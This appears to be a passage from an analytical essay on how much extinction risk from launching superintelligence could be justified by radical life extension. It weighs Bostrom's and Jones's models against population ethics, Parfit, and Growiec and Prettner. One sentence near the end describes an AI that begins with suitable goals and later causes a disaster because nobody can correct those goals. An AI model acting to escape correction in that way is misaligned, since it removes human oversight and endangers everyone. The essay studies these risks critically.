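How soon a trial could detect the benefit depends on how the treatment works. Suppose researchers give a drug to 1,000 men aged 70 and a placebo to another 1,000. If the death rate starts at 2.7% a year and doubles every eight years, about 155 men in the placebo group would die within five years. A drug that immediately halved death rates would reduce that number to about 81, and the effect would be clear. A drug that made the men age at half speed would reduce it only to about 140, a difference that could easily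 be due to chance. The effect of slower aging would be clear after ten years, when about 287 men on the drug would have died, compared with 349 on the placebo.

Slowing ageing would add far more years than halving death rates, but would take much longer to confirm. Researchers might shorten the wait by using biological measurements that predict survival, if they could first show that drugs that improve the measurement also lengthen life. More intelligence would help them find such measurements, but the evidence would still come partly from watching people age.

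Law and public acceptance could add further delays. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* thought that present laws probably would not let people put microscopic repair robots into their bodies, although governments might change those laws quickly or patients might travel to international waters. Some people would refuse the treatment anyway, but many would accept it if they were about to die.

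In a discussion of *The costs of caution*, a commenter pointed out that societies already accept slower medicine in return for safety. Ethical rules slow down trials, so some people die before a treatment reaches them. This is a fair precedent for caution about AI, but it does not show how much delay is worthwhile. The comparison is also limited because a drug trial mainly endangers volunteers, and nobody could opt out of an extinction risk.

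The same discussion included doubts about whether the poorest people would benefit, because science and technology do not by themselves change who has power. Unequal access reduces the average gain. If only half of humanity got the treatment that raises remaining life from 40 years to 48, the average would be 44 and the undiscounted cutoff would fall from 17% to 9%.

A delay before the medicine arrives matters much less to middle-aged people than to old ones. If full reversal of ageing comes 20 years after the launch instead of immediately, the cutoff for the person with 40 years left and a 3% time preference falls only from 31% to about 28%, because they would probably still be alive to receive it. Most 85-year-olds would die before it arrived, so they would face the danger of the launch with little chance of benefiting.

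### What the risky system adds to ordinary medicine

The benefits of a dangerous AI should include only the years of life that people would not gain otherwise. Jones's planner compares halved mortality with a future in which death rates never fall. Bostrom's simplest model uses the same baseline but assumes much longer lives if the launch succeeds.

Given past progress, death rates are unlikely to stay at their current level forever. Life expectancy at birth for American men rose from 61.4 years in 1940 (Social Security Administration, *Period Life Expectancy*, 2023) to 75.8 in 2023 (Social Security Administration, *Actuarial Life Table*). These are period figures, which describe how long people would live on average if a single year's death rates never changed. Cohort tables follow a generation until its last member dies, but statisticians usually lack the data to build one entirely from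 observed deaths (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, *United States Life Tables, 2024*, 2026).

Without AI, the person with 40 years left at present death rates can expect almost 43 if those rates keep falling by 0.73% a year. If AI halves death rates at once, but only by bringing forward improvements that would have come anyway, the undiscounted cutoff is about 10% instead of 16%. Under the actuaries' most optimistic assumption, a fall of 1.24% a year, the person can expect almost 45 years without AI, and the cutoff drops to about 6%. If ordinary progress continued on top of the halving, the cutoff would stay near 16%.

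Less dangerous AI could reduce the acceptable risk further. If narrow systems for designing drugs and diagnosing disease could provide four of the eight added years, the dangerous system would add only the other four. The cutoff would then be 1 − 44 ÷ 48, or about 8%, half the earlier figure. Nobody knows what share narrow systems could provide. The heart-recording trial suggests it is above zero, but reading heart recordings is far easier than understanding why people age.

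In 2026 DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that Bostrom's paper includes many scenarios for progress in AI safety but does not estimate the probability that biotechnology will greatly lengthen life over the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. Another reader replied that Bostrom had covered the point, because he modelled a steep fall in mortality before launch and found that it favors waiting longer. DaystarEld answered that Bostrom had shown what would follow from such a fall but had not estimated how likely it is, and that the main results implicitly assume a likelihood near zero.

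The criticism is correct about the main results, and a short calculation shows how much it matters. Let p be the probability that a person would get the same 1,400-year life without superintelligence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the treatment would arrive just as soon. The cutoff becomes:

δ* = (1 − p) × (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400)

If p, the chance of success by a safer route, is 10%, the undiscounted cutoff falls from 97% to 87%. If p is 50%, it falls to 49%. With a 3% time preference, the cutoff starts at 31%, and a p of 50% would lower it to about 16%. A small chance of a medical breakthrough therefore has little effect on Bostrom's conclusion, but a good chance would change it completely.

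A safer route could lower the acceptable risk even if it offered far less than 1,400 years. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing to half speed, it would give the person 65 years. Without discounting, a 95% risk would still be worth taking for superintelligence, because 65 years is very little compared with 1,400. With a 3% time preference, the cutoff would fall from 31% to about 17%, because 65 years would already provide most of the value the person places on 1,400.

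Bostrom expects little from advances made without superintelligence in the near term. He thinks AI systems just short of general human ability are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must pass long trials and then reach enough people to affect mortality worldwide. He considers a breakthrough without superintelligence more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face the same obstacles, at least at first, yet his simplest model lowers everyone's death rate as soon as the launch succeeds. A superintelligence might find ways to shorten the trials, but that is a further assumption.

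In the discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom added that technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow. He thought AI might speed it up before reaching superintelligence, and agreed that such progress would make it reasonable for people alive today to wait longer. He gave no probabilities, and DaystarEld asked for a numerical forecast.

Another commenter proposed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Like Bostrom's gamble, it offers an uncertain chance of a very long life, but its failure would not kill anyone else. Bostrom replied that present methods have a "somewhat decent chance" of already being good enough, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles look formidable. Low demand is a good reason to doubt that cryonics will save many lives. It also raises some doubt about how much people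 now alive would risk for a distant chance of living for centuries, though many may not believe that cryonics works.

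## Whether people not yet born count

Bostrom's cutoffs count only the years of people who are alive today, because he takes a person-affecting view. Jones takes the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, including people whose existence depends on the planner's choice. If AI killed everyone tomorrow, the loss on Bostrom's view would be about 40 years for each living person, while the total view would also include the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

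### The case for counting only people now alive

In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a person-affecting view on the basis that acts should be judged by whether any particular person could object to them out of self-interest. A stranger you let drown could object, but if you decline to create a happy person, nobody exists to object. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the idea by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

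The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, an awkward result of adding up welfare. On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members live extremely well. In Jones's units, eight billion people at the present American utility of 6 would be no better than 48 billion people at a utility of 1. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, reports that several theorists hoped to escape such results by holding that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, but that this principle has met severe criticism.

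A person-affecting view gives almost no weight to later generations in decisions about AI, even if it counts everyone who will in fact exist. This may seem arbitrary, since the next generation will certainly be born. But a decision as large as whether to launch superintelligence would change who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which children are born. Those children could not say that the decision had made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed.

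### The case for counting everyone

*Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) describes a hypothetical world in which everyone alive becomes sterile. Most people are unhappy about it, but their lives go on, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. On a person-affecting view, their unhappiness is a reason to object to this outcome. If something made up for it, such as much longer lives, the view would give no reason to object to the end of humanity.

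In a LessWrong post, a critic of Bostrom's paper applied the view to earlier generations. Suppose people in the Middle Ages, with 40 years left on average, could have accepted a 97% risk of extinction for a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. The gamble offers 42 expected years instead of 40, so by Bostrom's simplest calculation they should have taken it. If they had, almost certainly nobody now alive would have existed. Most people would think the calculation leaves out something important.

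A more formal argument comes from Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Suppose you must create either Amy, with a life barely worth living (a welfare of 1), or Bobby, with a wonderful life (a welfare of 100). Many person-affecting views permit you to create Amy, since Bobby will never exist to complain. Now add a third option, which is to create both of them with mediocre lives at a welfare of 10. Thornley argues that every answer these views could give is implausible:

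- If you may still create Amy alone at 1, you may deny her a better life merely because it would come with another person whose life is also good.
- If you may create both at 10, you may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life.
- If you may create only Bobby at 100, then a new option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

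Other person-affecting views require you to create Bobby from the start. Thornley objects that these views make right and wrong depend on irrelevant details, such as whether you carry out a choice by pulling one lever or two.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that future people count for nothing, but it does not show that they count as much as the living. Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we ought to create people who would have good lives, which leaves open how much the living should give up for them. But even a small weight on future people could matter a great deal, because there may be so many of them.

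### *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10 trillion stars, and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. On these figures, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

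Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximize total welfare should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to support developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally good, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of its value. Adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount on average. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

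The comparison depends heavily on the discount rate, but not on how many people each star could support, since that number cancels out. If welfare counts for 1% less with each year that passes, a one-year delay reduces the value of the whole future by about 1%, so the same percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about one year. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some discounting, and noted that utilitarians usually reject discounting welfare at all. But very long delays are not worthwhile at the rates economists normally use.

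The 2003 paper also considered a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom ranked that with other great disasters such as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of radical life extension in our lifetimes below about 1%. Since the people who received it might gain an enormous amount, even this chance would justify more emphasis on speed. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

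### Why Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out later generations

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out that balance in detail. Bostrom says the whole problem is probably too complex for one paper, so he examines it from a person-affecting standpoint and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. In a note at the top of the online version, he says that this later work might never get done, and that other factors would matter in deciding which timing is best all things considered. He also doesn't claim that he would endorse the person-affecting view all things considered.

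Haggstrom found such qualifications inadequate. He thought the focus on the living was very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, who wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That claim implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives. Haggstrom argued that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if the half he postpones may come too late to matter.

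The two papers are consistent, because the earlier one said that a person-affecting utilitarian should care more about speed. But Haggstrom is right that the order of publication affects how people use the results. Policymakers who read only the 2026 paper will find many tables of launch dates and no comparable estimate of what later generations would lose.

He also points out that living people care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom allows for concern about relatives and thinks its effects roughly cancel, since the young and the old care about each other. Bostrom also acknowledges concern for people who do not yet exist, but leaves it out of his calculations. With a 3% time preference, if someone values the survival of humanity as much as the 40 years they have left, their cutoff for the 1,400-year life falls from 44% to 28%, even though the calculation still considers only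 what living people want.

People disagree about how strong this concern is. In the discussion on LessWrong, one commenter took falling birth rates and weak climate policy as evidence that most people care little about the distant future. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such things than on benefits for current citizens. These examples suggest that people give future generations some weight, but much less than they give themselves.

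### Jones's result with less discounting

Because the total view counts later generations, it makes Jones's planner more cautious when AI only makes people richer. With γ at 2, less discounting lowers the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%.

When AI also halved mortality, the same change in the discount rate raised the cutoff from 30% to 91%, which surprised Jones.

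The effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, explains this. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. With the death rate, m, at 1%, the effective rate without AI is 0.55%. Halving the death rate lowers it to 0.05%, one-eleventh as much. If every year of life is equally good, the future with AI is therefore worth eleven times as much, and the cutoff is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 91%.

In the main case, the same half-point fall in mortality reduces the effective rate only from 2% to 1.5%. If Jones had set ρ − b at −0.5% rather than −0.45%, the effective rate with AI would have been zero and the value of the future with AI would have been infinite instead of finite. The planner would then have accepted any risk short of certain extinction.

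### The births behind the 91%

Jones does not say how much of the −0.45% is time preference and how much is births. The simplest interpretation is that the planner has no time preference and that 0.45 children are born each year for every 100 people alive. Deaths would then exceed births in both futures, and the population would halve about every 126 years without AI and about every 1,400 years with it.

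Because the birth rate per living person stays the same, people who live twice as long have twice as many children. Counting each child as belonging to one parent, the average person has 0.45 children in a 100-year life and 0.9 in a 200-year life. Over all later generations, this small difference becomes very large:

| For each person alive today | Without AI | With halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
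| Years that person will live | 100 | 200 |
| Number of people born later | 0.8 | 9 |
| Years those later people will live | 82 | 1,800 |
| Total years of life | 182 | 2,000 |

AI adds 1,818 years of life for each person alive today, but that person receives only 100 of them. The other 95% go to people not yet born, most of whom would never exist without AI. The planner accepts a 91% risk of extinction mainly because longer lives lead to many more births.

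Jones anticipates the objection that his assumption makes the population grow permanently faster. He answers it with his example of fixed births and fixed lifespans, in which doubling every life justifies a risk of up to 50%. If N people are born each year and each lives for LE years, the welfare of the society in a typical year is:

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

This example shows that a high cutoff does not require permanent population growth. It also fits family behavior better than the first example, because people mostly decide how many children to have without knowing how long they will live. But N × LE is the size of the population, so doubling the length of life still doubles the number of people alive.

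Suppose instead that the population stays at eight billion. With lifespans of 80 years, 100 million people are born each year. If lifespans double to 160 years, 50 million births a year are enough to keep the population constant. Eight billion people are still alive at any time, so if each year of life is as good as before, total welfare has not changed. The planner gains nothing from the longer lives and should accept no risk to obtain them.

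The same point applies to Jones's main result. The population is stable without AI only if the birth rate equals the 1% death rate, which makes time preference 2%. The table shows how the cutoffs change under different assumptions about births when γ is 2 and AI halves mortality. The right-hand column uses the lower discounting described above, with no time preference and a birth rate of 0.45%.

| Who counts, and how many are born | Main case, 10% growth | Less discounting, infinite consumption |
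|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with Jones's constant birth rate per living person | 29% | 91% |
| Everyone, with the same number of births each year as without AI | 21% | 52% |
| Everyone, with the same population as without AI | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Only people now alive | 22% | 52% |

The cutoffs in the third row are the same as those for an AI that has no effect on mortality. On the total view, therefore, Jones's finding that longer life can justify a much greater risk than higher consumption can depends on letting the population grow. It does not depend on this on the person-affecting view, because living people gain the extra years whatever happens to births.

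Nobody knows which assumption about births is most realistic. Fertility could fall further as people live longer, or rejuvenation could let people have children at 100. Governments might limit births if cities became crowded. In the very long run, the number of people may depend mainly on resources, as in *Astronomical Waste*, where each star supports 10 billion people however long they live. Longer lives would then mean fewer births, so the total view would give no reason to take risks to extend lives.

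### Longer lives or more lives

The total view's indifference in the third row will strike many people as wrong. It implies that nothing is lost when a healthy person dies at 80, as long as someone equally happy replaces them. Most people think a death is bad for the person who dies, and that the birth of a stranger doesn't make up for it.

A defender of the total view could reply that longer lives would probably make each year better. People would spend a smaller share of life in childhood and training, and lose friends and relatives less often. A planner who kept the population fixed would count these benefits. But Jones's model leaves them out, so they cannot support his figure of 29%.

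Another reply is that welfare should be judged over whole lives instead of year by year. This could further weaken the case for longer life. In the curve that Bostrom takes from health economics, doubling the length of a life multiplies its value by only 1.67. If the population were fixed, doubling lifespans would also halve the number of people who ever live, so total welfare would fall by about one-sixth. A planner who used this curve and counted everyone would therefore refuse the longer lives even if they carried no risk.

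The disagreement is partly about what a person is. *Person-moment affecting views* considers whether ethics should concern persons or the separate moments of their lives. If only moments matter, another year for a 90-year-old and the first year of a new child both consist of moments that would not otherwise exist, and it is hard to see why the 90-year-old should come first. Giving the 90-year-old priority requires believing that a continuing person matters in some way that the moments alone do not. Most people believe something like this, as Bostrom's surgery comparison assumes, though philosophers find it difficult to say what that extra importance is.

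A planner could count the welfare of future people and also treat each death as a loss in itself. Longer life would then be valuable even with a fixed population. But the planner would need to decide how bad a death is apart from the years of life lost, and Jones's method provides no number for that. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to go on living, not whether society would be better off if they survived or if new people replaced them.

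### Other threats to the future

The total view makes extinction extremely bad only if humanity would otherwise have lasted a long time. War, engineered diseases or some later technology might kill everyone even if nobody built superintelligence. Bostrom expects such dangers to increase and thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce them.

Suppose these other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity can then expect another 1,000 years, or 2,000 if a successful AI halves the yearly danger. With a constant population, equally good years and no time preference, the cutoff is 1 − 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 50%. This is the same formula as for a person whose mortality halves, with humanity's yearly chance of extinction replacing the person's death rate. If AI did nothing about the other dangers and brought no other benefit, the cutoff would be zero.

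Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) also weighs a one-time risk from AI against continuing risks from other sources. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but stressed that any estimate is very speculative. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. They might respond to better safety techniques by launching AGI sooner, so spreading those techniques would not always reduce the danger.

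Other threats also shorten the delays that *Astronomical Waste* would support. Its figure of 10 million years applies to a fall in total existential risk, so a planner must first subtract the risk that builds up during the wait. If other threats posed a 0.1% risk each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point. If AI would remove those threats entirely, the delay is worthwhile only if it makes the AI safer by more than that. At 0.01% a year, the same improvement would justify waiting a century. The size of the future does not affect this comparison, which makes it more useful than one that depends on the number of stars. But both yearly risks are invented, and there is little evidence about the true figure.

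### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Since both views have serious problems, a planner might give some weight to each. One method is to count living people in full, because both views include them, and multiply the welfare of future people by the probability that the total view is correct.

Suppose that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years at its present size, and that AI would not change this unless it caused extinction. There are then a million future years of life for each person alive today. Let w be the probability that the total view is correct. For Bostrom's choice between 40 years and 1,400 years, with no discounting, the cutoff becomes:

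δ* = 1 − (40 + w × 1,000,000) ÷ (1,400 + w × 1,000,000)

| Probability that the total view is correct (w) | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 57% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.3% |

Even someone who is 99% sure that only the living count should reject an extinction risk of more than 12%. The cutoff rises if AI would also protect humanity from other dangers. If success doubled humanity's future to two million years, that person's cutoff would be 53%.

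The weakness of this method is that it almost automatically favors the view with the largest numbers. *It's Good to Create Happy People* says that the far future could contain around 10⁵² people. With a number that large, a one-in-a-trillion probability that the total view is correct would settle the decision. The method also assumes that a year of life has the same value on both views, although neither view provides a way to compare its values with the other's.

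Bostrom has suggested that the person-affecting view might be one party in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where delegates for different moral views bargain with each other. Bargaining would prevent the total view from winning simply because its numbers are larger. The total view's delegates would care most about reducing the chance of extinction, while the person-affecting view's delegates would care most about getting the medicine to living people in time.

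The two sides could therefore trade. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a delay of about four years would reduce living people's expected gain by roughly a tenth. Delegates for the total view would want the delay if it cut extinction risk by more than other dangers raised it in the meantime. In return, they could support research on ageing that did not need superintelligence, so that more people now alive would survive the wait.

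## Whether a chance of extinction equals the same number of separate deaths

Jones and Bostrom disagree about whose welfare to count, but both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of one person in ten. Better medicine prevents separate deaths spread over decades, whereas extinction would kill everyone together. If that is worse than the same number of separate deaths, longer life justifies less extinction risk than their cutoffs allow.

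### How the formula makes them equal

Jones's planner adds up the utility of everyone alive, so the value of the future is proportional to the number of people who enter it. If adopting the AI kills a fraction s of humanity for certain and spares the rest, the future is worth (1 − s) × U₁. If adoption instead kills everyone with probability δ, the future is worth (1 − δ) × U₁ on average. These values are equal when s equals δ. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series where Jones presented the model in 2023, summarizes the planner's choice as "lives vs lives".

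The argument for this equality is that each person faces the same danger either way. Someone with a 10% chance of dying tomorrow stands to lose the same years of life whether or not everyone else would die too. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives each person a yearly risk m of dying alone and a yearly risk M of dying in human extinction. For people who care only about their own consumption, equal increases in m and M reduce expected lifetime utility by the same amount. If nobody would pay more to avoid one risk than the other, a planner who serves their interests has no obvious reason to treat the risks differently.

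Few people are that selfish, and Jones accepts that many would reject the equality. Caring about one's family is not enough to reject it, because a parent's children each face the same 10% risk in both cases. The difference is that separate deaths leave survivors to raise the orphans, finish the work of the dead and remember them. But separate deaths would also leave billions of people grieving, which extinction would not.

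The equality also depends on the assumption in Jones's model that births are proportional to the number of people alive. Under that assumption, a society that lost a tenth of its members would stay a tenth smaller forever, but real populations can recover. Markus Brunnermeier, who hosted Jones's lecture, described existential risk as the opposite of resilience, a shock with no recovery.

Suppose that the population would otherwise be constant, that time preference is 2% a year, and that after a disaster the population shortfall shrinks by 2% a year. Counting all generations, the certain death of one-tenth of humanity then means a loss of 2.5 discounted years of life per person originally alive, while a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of five. With time preference at 0.1%, the chance of extinction is 21 times as bad as the certain deaths. So a planner who counts later generations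 should treat the two as equal only if the population would never recover from the deaths. Recovery makes no difference to a planner who counts only people already alive.

If a planner considers a given chance of extinction k times as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths, Jones's cutoffs fall to 4.9% ÷ k for growth alone and 29% ÷ k for growth with halved mortality. The higher cutoff is 14.5% if k is 2, and falls below 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range, if k is about 3. Growth with halved mortality still justifies about six times as much risk as growth alone. But its cutoff no longer has a floor of 25%, because aversion to extinction increases only the loss from extinction, whereas a higher value of life also increases the gain from living longer.

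### Parfit's comparison and what people say about it

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case that extinction is uniquely bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all of human history.

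Under Jones's formula, going from 99% of people killed to 100% is only one ninety-ninth as bad as going from peace to 99%. A planner who thinks the last step is worse needs a k of at least 1.98, which lowers the 29% cutoff to less than 15%. Parfit's reasons imply a far higher k, but they depend on the value of future generations. Someone who rejects that value can still think extinction is especially bad because it ends projects that living people care about, though this reason doesn't imply a specific value for k.

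Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants from the British and American public and British student populations. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter chose the second.

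When the researchers changed the victims from humans to zebras, the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose to a little under half. It rose about as much when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. Reminding participants that humanity would recover from the smaller disaster, but never from the larger, brought the share to around half. When the researchers added that survivors would go on to build a much better world, roughly three-quarters agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and think about the long-run loss only when something draws their attention to it.

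The basic result seems to support Jones, but only weakly. If badness were proportional to deaths, the step from nobody to 80% would be four times as bad as the step from 80% to 100%. Someone could therefore think extinction up to 1.6 times as bad as the formula implies and still give the majority answer, and a k of 1.6 would already reduce the 29% cutoff to about 18%. The version with the better world is also the closest to the choice about AI, because success with AI means a richer and longer-lived humanity. But the participants were ranking outcomes and were not offered extra years of their own lives in exchange for the risk.

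### Whether shared risk is fairer

Another argument is that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is better than the certain death of one-tenth of humanity, because everyone shares the same fate. With separate deaths, a minority lose everything while most people survive.

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that wanting to share risks equally can commit a planner to preferring plans with a greater chance of catastrophe. Suppose that under one plan, one of two workers certainly dies and the other is safe, while under another, each independently faces a 50% risk of death. Most people find the second plan fairer, and the expected number of deaths is one in both. But the second plan has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one worker and a 25% chance of killing both. Choosing it because it is fairer therefore means accepting a chance of two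 deaths, which the first plan rules out.

If the planner cares only about how many people die, preferring the fairer plan therefore means preferring that coin toss to one certain death. The coin toss is a small version of the gamble on extinction. But a planner who also cares directly about who faces the risk can consistently want equal chances and still dread losing everybody.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey reached a similar preference in a different way in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010). For each possible outcome, his planner finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these levels over the possible outcomes. If the planner dislikes inequality, the level for an unequal outcome is below that outcome's average welfare. In Jones's units, where a living person has a utility of 6 and a dead one 0, suppose the planner finds the level by averaging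 the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result. The certain death of one-tenth of humanity is then as bad as everyone having a utility of 4.86. A 10% chance of extinction is worth 5.4, so it is only as bad as the certain death of about 5% of people.

This conflicts with the moral judgement of most people, who would hardly call a disaster better because it left no survivors. It also assumes that everyone loses the same amount. Extinction would kill newborns and 90-year-olds on the same day, so the total length of people's lives would be very unequal, with some having had ninety years and others a few hours.

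### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his formula can stand for either the probability that everyone dies or, more generally, the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A reader objected that the formula would then also imply that we should kill 97% of people for certain if this gave the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, which almost everyone would consider an atrocity.

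The reader went further and argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the atrocity, because the 3% who survive the atrocity can have children and rebuild, while nobody can if the gamble fails. The reader also tried to remove other differences between the cases. A lottery could choose the victims, giving everyone the same chance, and it could choose whole groups of families and friends to avoid separating people who loved each other. On this argument, anyone who rejected the killing and gave even slight weight to future generations would also have to reject the gamble.

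Bostrom replied that the simple formula shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are identical. A lottery also gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

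The reader answered that the objection does not depend on the 97% figure. In one of Bostrom's models that allow for delay, it would be optimal to launch while the risk was still 32%, and the reader thought that killing a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries would also be monstrous.

Bostrom's appeal to unequal outcomes is the weaker reply, since it makes the gamble better only because failure would leave no lucky survivors. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is more serious. Most people think a surgeon may offer a patient a dangerous operation but may not kill one patient to save two others. Yet a company that launched a system it believed had a 32% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing progress to continue. Unlike the surgeon offering an operation, it would also be acting without the agreement of the people it put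 at risk.

The objection shows that a rise in average life expectancy cannot justify a launch by itself. Justifying it also requires a principle that explains why people may impose the gamble on others but not the lottery. The objection does not prove that the gamble is wrong, because one act can have a better outcome than another and still be the worse thing to do.

### Children as a hedge against death

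*The Paradox of Doom* offers an evolutionary reason to fear shared deaths more than separate ones. Reproduction partly insures against individual death, because children carry on the family after their parents die, but not against extinction, because the children die too.

A family line of 100 people that loses one-tenth of its members in each generation can replace them by having slightly larger families, and it will almost certainly still exist after ten generations. If instead there is a 10% chance in each generation that everyone dies, the line has only a 35% chance of lasting that long. Natural selection should therefore favor more caution about the shared danger, even though each individual's risk is the same in both cases. The economist Arthur Robson had made this point about shared risks that fall short of extinction.

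Growiec and Prettner calculate how quickly different decision-makers should discount the future if danger is their only reason for impatience:

| Whose welfare counts | Yearly discount factor | With a constant population |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
| A family line that values all its members equally | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| A gene, which each child only partly inherits | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α) |

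Here b is the birth rate, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much of a parent's genetic code survives in the next generation. In a constant population, a family that values all its members equally ignores ordinary mortality, since a birth makes up for each death, but it never ignores the risk of extinction.

The extinction risk that longer life justifies depends on how much having children makes up for a person's own death. For a selfish person with a time preference of 1% and a yearly death rate of 1%, halving the death rate justifies an extinction risk of up to 25% under the simple rule. If having children makes up for half of the loss from the person's own death, the cutoff falls to about 17%. If children make up for all of it, the cutoff is zero, because the person loses nothing by dying and being replaced.

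Hardly anyone is that detached about their own death. Parents pay for medical treatment and safer cars partly for their own sake. The evolutionary argument also explains why people might have certain feelings, but it doesn't show that a planner should follow them. Still, anyone who takes comfort in knowing that others will outlive them has a reason to accept less extinction risk than the selfish calculation allows.

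The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that societies that accept they are in danger might spend less on projects that would protect them later. A greater risk of extinction makes the future less certain, which gives people less reason to invest in it. If the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% of its full value to about 61%. Growiec and Prettner recognize an exception when people believe that a measure will reduce the risk. Most prevention falls under that exception, so the paradox applies mainly to slow or doubtful measures.

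### Longer life as a fall in background risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious answer than Jones. They ask what immediate risk of extinction a planner should accept in return for AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With time preference of 3% and utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the acceptable risk is 0.28%. It rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

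Unlike Jones, they also consider extinction that comes later. An AI might begin with goals that suit people, then cause a disaster because nobody can correct those goals when circumstances change. If an AI were certain to end humanity, the planner in their main case would accept it only if the end came at least 196 years after it took control.

The 0.28% cutoff depends heavily on how they value life. They set utility at zero when consumption is 1, which they describe as a minimum for subsistence. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 in the same units. If those units are dollars, living on one dollar a year is no better than death, and a year of life today is worth about $20 million, or about 430 times a year's consumption. In Jones's calibration, it is worth six times a year's consumption. Moving the zero point to match Jones's ratio, and changing nothing else, raises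 the cutoff to about 16%.

Such a high value of life should have little effect on the case for longer life, since it raises both the value of longer life and the loss from extinction. But Growiec and Prettner do not repeat Jones's calculation with lower mortality. Instead, they observe that AI might reduce the background risk of extinction from causes such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and call this equivalent to Jones's exercise, in which AI cures diseases. They then set this benefit aside as small, since natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred, but a badly designed AI could shorten it to decades. They add that AI might also raise the background risk, for instance by designing deadly pathogens.

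The comparison is mathematically correct because a yearly risk of extinction and a yearly death rate enter the discount rate in the same way, but the quantities are very different. If humanity could otherwise expect to last 3,000 years, the background risk is about 0.03% a year. With a time preference of 3%, halving that risk justifies an immediate extinction risk of only about 0.5%. Jones halves a death rate of 1% a year, which is thirty times as large as the background risk. If the 3% discount rate included ordinary mortality of 1%, halving that mortality would raise their main cutoff from 0.28% to about 17%.

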